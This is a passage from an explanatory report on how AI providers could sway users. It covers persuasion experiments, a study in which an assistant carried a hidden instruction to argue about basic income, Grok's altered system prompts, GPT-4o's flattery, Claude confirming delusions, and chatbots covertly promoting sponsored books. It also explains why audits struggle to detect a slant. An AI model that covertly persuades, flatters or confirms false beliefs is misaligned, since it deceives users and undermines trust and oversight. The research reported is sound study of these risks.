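People may also be less inclined to argue with a machine. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants chatted with an AI about a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in his pilot studies thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. The source seems to matter less for written messages. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports on a survey experiment with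 over 1,500 Americans in which labeling messages as AI-generated made no difference to how persuasive they were.

Chatbots can also spread false beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot argued either for the theory or against it. Average belief changed substantially in both directions, and people trusted AI more after talking to the chatbot that argued for the theory. Instructing the chatbot to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for it. Both protections work well against a dishonest customer but less well against a dishonest provider.

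### Campaign adverts and champion debaters

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants. The researchers measured the percentage of people who supported a policy, so a point in their results is a percentage point of support, not a point on Hackenburg's 100-point scale.

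On the immigration question, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points more than an unrelated video did. A campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5 points. On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised support by 14 points. A technical fault stopped the minimum wage advert from playing, so the researchers used an older study to estimate that it would have raised support by about 6 points. The chatbots also had more time than the adverts, and wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation.

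In the later experiment, from November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking may be out of date. The instruction to use facts helped Claude and Grok but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0, so the advice to pack in information doesn't suit every model. A model declined to take a side in only one conversation.

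AI systems were more persuasive than experienced human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used nearly 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people. Compared with a neutral chat, randomly chosen members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points on the 100-point scale, the best performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They were also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for charity, which is a better test than a survey answer because donating cost people money.

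The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made an AI write as briefly and as slowly as a debater, its lead over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. So the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time available, and it depends on people being willing to read what the AI writes.

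### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

All those participants had agreed to discuss a subject someone else chose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and the chatbot has a secret aim. They built an assistant with web search, voice and a phone app, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters recruited in California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the test began.

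The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction, while the other 1,738 used the ordinary version. During the final survey, 632 of those using the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation, and everyone else chatted about autumn.

The subject was universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation, and an AI company might want people to support it. Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to argue against whatever the user already thought about the policy. It was to add one or two sentences when a suitable topic came up, at most once per conversation. If none did, it was not to mention basic income.

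The table also includes an earlier pilot by the same researchers, in which they asked people to discuss social media with the assistant. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ.

| Test | What the assistant did | Shift towards its side |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income, hidden | Added a sentence or two when an opening came up | 0.034 after eight weeks |
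| Basic income, open | Argued its case in one conversation | 0.36 immediately afterwards |
| Social media, hidden | Gave only the favourable side when the user discussed the subject | 0.17 during the pilot, 0.10 three weeks later, 0.03 after nine weeks |

The hidden arguments about basic income moved people by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the open conversation moved them by 0.49. The researchers also counted how many people would support paying every adult $1,500 a month. By that measure, eight weeks of hidden arguments moved 1 percent of people, and one open conversation moved 21 percent.

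The 1 percent figure is uncertain, because the data are compatible with anything from a shift of 3.7 points towards the assistant's side to a shift of 1.6 points away from it. The average of three questions is more precise, but it is still barely distinguishable from zero. The study rules out a large average effect from this instruction.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the people whose assistant had the hidden instruction had seen a mention. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story and some suggested topics about money to everyone's home screen. By the end, 60 percent had seen at least one mention. The researchers estimate that reaching that share without those additions would have taken another eleven weeks.

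When an opening did come up, the assistant said little about basic income, typically 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. When it argued against basic income, it often listed the policy's benefits first, and some of its remarks took no clear side. Only 44 percent of users ever had a conversation in which it clearly argued its assigned side.

The researchers checked whether rarity alone could explain the result. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received such an argument by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, the effect on each of them would be:

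0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as people whose chats had offered the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. A couple of sentences in the middle of a reply to a budget question don't seem to persuade people much. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and the hidden arguments did poorly at both.

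The comparison with the open conversation is somewhat unfair, though, because the researchers measured that conversation's effect straight away, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening within a day of that survey, the hidden instruction shifted opinion by about 0.10 standard deviations, three times the overall figure. These people weren't a random group, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades.

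Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small, so their study doesn't show how much of the open conversation's effect lasted. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. If the same share had lasted here, the open conversation's effect would have shrunk from 21 points to 8 or 9, still far more than the hidden effect of 1 point.

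The need for secrecy also limited what the assistant could say. Users notice when a chatbot keeps raising an unrelated subject, as Grok did in 2025, so the researchers tested the instruction on real opening messages and revised it until the additions sounded natural. During the experiment, another AI model checked for clumsy additions, and the software deleted any closing paragraph that seemed forced before the user saw it.

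Users still noticed a slight difference. On five-point scales, people whose assistant had the hidden instruction rated it 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people whose assistant had the ordinary one. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. They may be right, but these users trusted the assistant as much as the others did, and the two groups showed no clear difference in how much they used it. Participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasion, so ordinary customers might be less suspicious.

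The social-media pilot may be more relevant to what a provider would do. The assistant's side was again secret, but users were already discussing the subject, so it could answer at length. The researchers told it to present the benefits, not to volunteer any harms, and to steer web searches towards favourable sources. Compared with an assistant told to be balanced, it moved opinion five times as far as the hidden arguments about basic income did. The researchers hadn't registered a plan for the pilot in advance, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the main experiment.

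A provider with something to sell could wait for users to ask about it. The woman with the mortgage asked for advice, and would read a long answer about two-year and five-year rates carefully. None of these experiments tested purchases, but hidden political persuasion was so weak in them because the assistant had few chances to bring up politics, and that limit wouldn't protect her.

### One point across 100 million users

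If a provider with 100 million users gave its assistant a hidden instruction like the one in the basic-income experiment, a shift of 1 percentage point would change the position of 1 million people. This assumes that all the users are American adults, that they respond as the participants did, and that no other source pushes them the other way.

However, the assistant in the experiment always argued against the user's existing opinion, while a provider with its own aim would push everybody in the same direction. If half the users already agreed with the provider, only the other 50 million could be won over, and 1 percent of them is 500,000. The estimate has a wide range, so the figure would be 1.85 million at the upper end, while at the lower end the provider would lose supporters.

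A shift on an attitude scale is even harder to interpret. An average shift of 0.05 points on a five-point scale among 100 million people is equivalent to 5 million people moving one point each. The policy would gain 5 million supporters if they all went from neutral to "somewhat support", but none if they all went from "strongly oppose" to "somewhat oppose".

Persuading someone to support a policy doesn't always change their vote either. Suppose that 60 percent of the 500,000 people in this example vote, and that one in twenty of those voters chooses a candidate because of basic income. That would change 15,000 votes across the country, roughly 600 of them in Pennsylvania, where about 4 percent of Americans live. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. On these assumptions the provider would fall far short of that,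 although 600 votes could decide a very close local race.

A provider might change more votes by concentrating on people who ask how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that, in one week in September 2026, users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent of American conversations with its assistant, Claude. If 100 million users each had ten conversations a week, they would make 100,000 such requests a week, or 800,000 over eight weeks. About 32,000 of those would come from Pennsylvania. If each came from a different voter, and a slanted answer changed one vote in ten, 3,200 votes would change, five times as many as from the hidden remarks about basic income.

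One in ten may be too high. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which six-minute chats with an AI moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Most people's views of presidential candidates are much firmer than their views of basic income. But people who ask an assistant how to vote may be unusually undecided, and nobody has measured how they respond.

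### Years of use, many topics and rival assistants

Eight weeks is short compared with the years for which people may keep an assistant. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, but it was so small that slow growth would have been hard to see. The pilot gives a rough idea of what to expect. Its effect halved about every four weeks. If each hidden argument fades at that rate and new ones keep arriving steadily, the total approaches a ceiling:

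effect after *t* weeks = ceiling × (1 − ½^(*t*/4))

After eight weeks, the effect would already be three-quarters of its maximum. A measured effect of 0.034 would therefore imply a maximum of about 0.045, so even ten years of the same treatment would add only about 0.011.

That reassuring conclusion depends on the effect fading completely. If a tenth of each argument's effect never fades, the same calculation gives about 0.23 standard deviations after five years, more than half the effect of the open conversation. The pilot can't show which is true, because a tenth of its original effect would be too small to detect among so many different answers. Only a much larger or longer experiment could settle this.

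People who had used an assistant for years might also trust it more. In the basic-income experiment, participants who trusted the assistant beforehand seemed to change their views more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers gave their assistant its secret aim only through the system prompt. A provider could train a model to persuade and keep adjusting it whenever users became suspicious.

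An assistant might also lean the same way on many subjects at once, for example by always presenting regulation as a burden. Several small shifts might then reinforce one another, or users might become suspicious sooner. Velez and colleagues think outsiders would find a broad slant more easily because it would appear in so many answers. One existing tool, *IssueBench* (2025), combines 212 political issues, three ways of framing each and 3,916 kinds of writing request into about 2.5 million prompts that researchers can use to detect a model's usual slant. But a provider that gave different users opposite arguments, as the basic-income experiment did, could look balanced on average.

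*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that chatbots made people less confident in their political views for up to three weeks, but attempts to make them more confident failed. A provider might therefore find it easier to make users doubt their views than to make them more certain.

Most of these experiments also had no one arguing the other side. In real life, people hear other arguments from friends, newspapers and rival assistants, and some of these influences would cancel out. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, a later correction reversed the false beliefs that the chatbot had encouraged. But a correction helps only the people who see it, and someone who relies on one assistant for everything may never see one.

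Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in real life as in experiments, its effects should be visible by now, since every political campaign has access to it. He finds no evidence of them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has already caused large shifts in opinion. It is weaker evidence against small, hidden shifts, because election polls are often wrong by more than a point and would not reveal them.

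## Changes that providers made to assistants already in use

The people in those experiments had agreed to take part in a study, but providers have also changed assistants without asking the millions of people who were already using them. In 2025 somebody at xAI gave the chatbot Grok a political instruction, and OpenAI accidentally trained ChatGPT to flatter its users. Outsiders caught both changes within days. In 2026 OpenAI openly added advertising to ChatGPT, placing it outside the answers. Experiments suggest that most people would not notice if sponsors started to influence the answers.

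### Grok's political instructions

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. Grok answered and then brought up attacks on white farmers in South Africa. It kept returning to the subject for a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that when a user asked why, Grok replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to discuss the subject. Chatbots are often wrong about their own instructions, but xAI soon confirmed that there had been an instruction.

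xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's system prompt without permission at about 3:15 that morning to make it give "a specific response on a political topic". According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its normal review but didn't say who was responsible. Musk, xAI's owner, had accused South Africa's leaders of pushing for genocide against white people, so the instruction matched his known views, but that doesn't show that he ordered it.

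xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out. This time it promised extra checks and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online.

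A worse episode followed less than two months later. On 4 July Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly". Over that weekend xAI told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction on 8 July and started deleting posts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) shows that publishing the prompts had helped, because anyone could read the new instruction.

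But xAI then gave a different cause, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said that a code update late on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours until xAI disabled the bot. Both causes may have contributed. If xAI is right, though, Grok was following instructions that the company thought it had retired. A published prompt is useful only if it is the one running, and outsiders can't easily check that.

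A few days later Musk wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt". Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes the post, in which he blames "garbage" in the underlying model and expects the next one to be much better. He said he wanted to avoid both left-wing and Nazi answers. Every provider has to settle its assistant's political tone somehow, but here the owner was adjusting it personally and planned to do more of this through training. A change made through training is harder for outsiders to examine than an edit to a published prompt, because it leaves no text for them to read.

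Nobody appears to have measured whether either episode changed anyone's beliefs. The South Africa remarks probably persuaded few people, since even carefully disguised remarks had little effect in the eight-week experiment on basic income.

### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon found that the updated model praised almost any idea they put to it. Experts and former executives also complained, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), and some of the model's answers supported outright delusions.

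OpenAI completed the release on Friday and had noticed a problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, and software rates each one using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

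Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test results and the users' response. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to treat flattery as a reason to block a release. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and now says that it will announce subtle changes too.

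Users noticed the flattery because it was so excessive. A version that flattered half as much would presumably have passed the same tests and drawn fewer complaints. OpenAI said the update had also validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions, but it did not report measuring what users came to believe during those days.

### Distorted beliefs in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper calls someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't match those values. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so it covers accidental flattery as well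 as deliberate manipulation.

Transcripts rarely show a user's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could have distorted the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation would be rated severe for beliefs if the assistant confirmed a delusion, and for value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to the assistant.

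| What the ratings showed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had actually become distorted | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against her own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
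| Signs that a user's value judgements had actually become distorted | none found |

At the rate in the first row, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases a day. The problem was concentrated in personal subjects. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. The distortion came mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already believed, and only occasionally from it inventing facts. Claude gave emphatic replies such as "CONFIRMED" to some users who thought relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

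Sharma and colleagues regard their figures for actual distortion as minimums, because someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to say so. That is reasonable, but the figures could also be too high. If the rating model wrongly flagged distorted beliefs in one conversation in 2,000, that would account for the whole 0.048 percent. In the researchers' checks, over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is too loose a test to rule this out. The researchers also could not ask users what they believed before and after their conversations.

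For providers, the most important finding is that users clicked the thumbs-up button more often than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. OpenAI added this kind of feedback to its training in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training. It sometimes scored the more distorting reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour honest and harmless replies. Among conversations on which users had left feedback, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed.

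### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced this change in advance, in January 2026. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles, including "answer independence", the promise that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI also promised always to offer a way to avoid ads and to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

OpenAI began showing ads on 9 February to adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. It chose the ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. It barred ads near topics such as health and politics. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries.

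The ads have also become more varied:

- In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents". A user who clicks on an ad can have a conversation with an AI agent that a business sponsors.
- In October, OpenAI said that it would test picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).
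- In November, OpenAI made deals with two advertising-technology firms, as reported in The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

None of these alters the answer itself, and there is no sign in these reports that OpenAI has broken its promise. EconoTimes reports that even the short introduction above each ad comes from a different model, which is meant to keep it neutral. But an advertiser may not need to influence the answers, because a Sponsored Agent gives it the kind of open conversation that worked so well in the basic-income experiment.

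OpenAI's incentives have changed too. By August, advertisers in most campaigns were paying by the click or aiming for outcomes such as purchases, which gives OpenAI a reason to want users to act on the ads. The answer just above an ad could easily affect whether they do.

Rules about where ads can appear also leave room for interpretation. In October, OpenAI presented WeightWatchers as one of its success stories, since the company had won customers more cheaply through ChatGPT than through search ads. A ban on ads near health topics still allows a diet company to advertise next to a recipe, even though the person asking for the recipe may well be thinking about her weight.

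Ads can also reach an assistant through other companies' tools, such as a hotel search, which many assistants connect to using a standard called MCP. *Ads for Agents* (2026) describes how some of these tools put ads into the results that the model reads before it writes its answer. A provider could therefore pass on other companies' ads even if it keeps its own ads separate from the assistant's answers.

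### Do people notice a sponsored answer?

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can steer shoppers. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

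The detection score in the table is the share of books that were actually sponsored among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
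| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would have produced about 20 percent. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the effect came from the chatbot's wording. Labels and a warning barely reduced the effect, and the small drop could be due to chance. Hiding the promotion roughly halved the effect, from 41 points above chance to 21. A hidden aim still worked much better here than it did with basic income, probably because these people had come for a recommendation.

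Only 14.6 percent of participants in the hidden version suspected any bias, though those who did could usually say which books the chatbot had promoted. Afterwards the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone exchange their book for a dollar. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, but most of those who had meant to keep it still did.

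This is good evidence that people miss sponsored advice, but the stakes were low. Because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random, sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and nobody lost money by choosing one. People might check more carefully before they sign a mortgage. Other research also suggests that labels have little effect on people. *Ads for Agents* cites a 2025 study in which users often failed to recognise ads in a chatbot's answers even when the answers disclosed them. *LLMAdBench* (2026) adds that users sometimes preferred the answers with undisclosed ads. Labels seem to affect AI agents more, since a "Sponsored" label makes them less likely to pick an item.

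A sponsored recommendation can also be plainly worse for the user. In an earlier test of 23 models, most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge in their instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on that test by trying out ways for ordinary users to counter the nudge. The most effective was a request of about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) for a table. It cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten openly available models, and to zero for two of OpenAI's. This defence takes very little effort, but the user has to think of it, and it won't help if the software has already left the cheaper flight out of the search results.

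### Could outsiders detect a slight, consistent lean?

People noticed the change to Grok because it raised South Africa in answers about baseball, and because those answers were public, so strangers could compare them. GPT-4o's flattery happened in private chats, but it arrived over two days, and users could recognise it without specialist knowledge. A careful provider could avoid these signs by slanting answers only when the user had already raised the subject, saying nothing false, and introducing the change over several months.

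No individual user would be likely to notice, but an organisation that asked the same question many times might. Suppose an assistant recommends each of two equally good banks half the time, and the provider then raises one bank's share by *d*. An auditor compares answers from before and after the change. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly this many answers from each period:

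*n* ≈ 3.92 ÷ *d*²

Detecting a shift of 5 percentage points requires about 1,570 answers per period, and detecting a shift of 1 point requires about 39,200. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes an audit limited to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, collecting the answers for one period would take 31 hours for the larger shift and about a month for the smaller one.

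To detect a change, an auditor must have picked the right question and saved the answers beforehand, which is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. Auditors often send their questions through the interface for software developers, which is easier to automate, but the results don't reliably match what people see in the chatbot. Providers' terms of service may forbid automated use of the chatbot, even for research. Test accounts also lack the long histories of real users, so they could miss a bias that depends on what the provider knows about someone.

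Outside researchers have started auditing ChatGPT's ads. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports on an audit from August 2026, in which four researchers set up 91 simulated accounts and found that those with lower-income profiles were more likely to see ads. But they studied visible ads, and bias in an answer is much harder to show.

Even a clear difference between two periods would only show that the answers had changed. Providers often update their models (OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year), and any update can shift thousands of answers for innocent reasons. Showing that a shift was deliberate would require the provider's records or testimony from an employee.

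### Do competition and publicity prevent it?

A more optimistic view is that no provider would dare manipulate its users, because users can leave, journalists are watching, and a company that secretly sold its answers would risk its whole business for a little extra revenue. The incidents partly support this view. xAI switched off its bot within a day in July 2025, and OpenAI withdrew its update within a week and changed how it tests new ones. Some rivals also compete on trust, which gives people an alternative to providers with advertisers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) records Anthropic's promise that Claude will carry no ads or unrequested product placements, and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

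But publicity didn't stop Grok's problems from recurring. Another incident followed the February one in May, and a third came in July, despite the promises xAI had made in May. Competition also rewards providers for giving users what they like, and OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering version. In the book experiment, people who used a chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was secretly working for a sponsor. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust. That is reassuring about labelled ads, but a hidden bias might not affect those measures either.

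Few users seem ready to leave over ordinary ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes a poll of 409 users in which 83 percent said they would keep using free versions that carried ads. They might react quite differently if they found out that somebody had secretly paid for the answers they were getting.

Rival companies may be the most likely to tell users that a provider has sold influence over its answers. They can easily afford to ask 39,200 questions, and proof that a competitor had done this would be worth a great deal to them. But a rival gains nothing from exposing a practice that it also follows.

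## When the provider ends the service

A provider has power over its users if it can end the service, even if it never alters what they read. When Second Sight ran out of money, it left hundreds of people with unsupported implants in their eyes. When NeuroVista failed, a woman lost a brain implant that she had come to regard as part of herself. OpenAI retired a chatbot model that some of its users loved. None of these companies used the threat of withdrawal to influence anyone's beliefs, so the cases are only indirect evidence of that danger. But they show how much people can come to depend on a service, and therefore what they might put up with to keep it.

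### An eye implant without a maker

Second Sight's Argus II implant gave some vision to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease of the retina. Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) explains how it worked. A video camera in a pair of sunglasses sent pictures to a processing unit, which reduced them to a pattern of 60 pixels. A transmitter in the glasses beamed the pattern to the implant, whose electrodes stimulated the eye many times a second. The signals travelled up the optic nerve to the brain, and the user saw a crude image in black, white and grey. Terry Byland, who had an Argus II in one eye and an earlier model in the other, could see people's arms move and the white stripes of a pedestrian crossing.

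More than 350 people received Second Sight's Argus II implant. According to MedTech Dive, US regulators let the company sell it from 2013 under a humanitarian exemption, but sales fell short of expectations. In July 2019 the company wrote to users that it was discontinuing the implant. It promised that their level of support would not change and said it had secured future supplies.

Eight months later Second Sight ran out of money. It laid off most of its staff and sold its laboratory equipment, laptops and shelves, but it didn't tell the users. Some found out when they had a medical problem and nobody answered the phone. Ross Doerr had just heard that he was eligible for a software upgrade. When he called his therapist, he learned that she had lost her job and that he wouldn't get the upgrade. He concluded that lifetime support lasts only as long as the company that promises it.

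If the glasses or the processing unit broke, a user could get a replacement while stocks lasted, though most users apparently didn't know about the stocks until journalists asked. Nobody could repair the implant itself, so if it failed, the user could either have it surgically removed or live with a dead device in her eye. Barbara Campbell was already living with one. In 2013 her implant beeped and shut down while she was changing trains in the New York subway, and it never worked again. Second Sight was still in business then, so her case shows that an implant can fail even with the company's support.

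Users also lost access to people who understood the device. When Doerr's doctor wanted to check for a brain tumour, he couldn't find out whether an MRI scan would be safe. His dentist was afraid to take an X-ray.

Development of the technology has continued after the support ended. In 2022 Second Sight merged with a maker of drug implants to form Vivani Medical, which kept Second Sight's newer project, a brain implant called Orion that stimulates the visual cortex directly. Koff (2026) reports in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* that Vivani put Orion into a subsidiary, Cortigent, and agreed in the summer of 2026 to merge it into ClearOne, a listed company that had sold off its conferencing business. ClearOne plans to raise between $10 million and $15 million. Koff thinks that bringing Orion to its first commercial sale could cost ten times as much, so anyone who joins its next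 trial will depend on another company with uncertain funding.

### "It was me, it became me"

NeuroVista's implant recorded brain activity to predict epileptic seizures. Surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of the brain and ran wires through the neck to a unit below the collarbone. Software adapted to each patient's recordings and sent its predictions to a handheld device, so the patient could take medication or get somewhere safe. Fifteen people in Australia received the implant after drugs had failed to control their seizures.

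Rita Leggett had epilepsy from birth and received her brain implant at 49, according to downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. She told researchers she could now bathe and bake safely, and make decisions without worrying about the next seizure. "It was me, it became me," she said of the device. But investors were uneasy about putting a computer inside the skull, the Star-Telegram reports, and NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013. The participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett later said she would have done anything to keep hers.

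In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook draw on interviews over six years with a woman whose brain implant was removed. They report that she gained new abilities to act and decide with the implant, and suffered lasting trauma when she lost them. They call hers the first reported case of its kind and potential evidence that the removal infringed her rights.

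One case shows that removing an implant can do this kind of harm, but not how common the harm is. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen participants. Four said that the device gave them more confidence or control, but only Leggett described becoming one with it. Another woman found its constant beeping and red warnings so distressing that she became depressed, and she may well have been glad to have it removed. Even if the six had been a random sample, a result of one in six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1 percent to about 64 percent.

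The case also cannot show exactly what Leggett lost. When surgeons removed the device, her seizures became unpredictable again, which would upset anyone who had had two years of warnings, whether or not they felt fused with the machine. To separate the effect of losing the warnings from that of losing the device itself, researchers would need to study someone who lost the implant but got equally good warnings from another source.

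It's also unclear how much choice she had. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) describes the removal as non-voluntary, while other accounts say that participants were acting on advice. This may have made little practical difference, because the implant would not have given her warnings for long without a company to run it.

### GPT-4o, removed twice

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and took the old model away from most users without notice. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company changed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers.

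Even these customers didn't always get the model they had chosen. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that it could switch to another model in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) treats this as part of the same dispute, because users could lose the model for a single reply as well as permanently.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The group was larger than that percentage suggests, because 0.1 percent of every 100 million daily users is 100,000 people, and people on the free plan could not choose the model at all.

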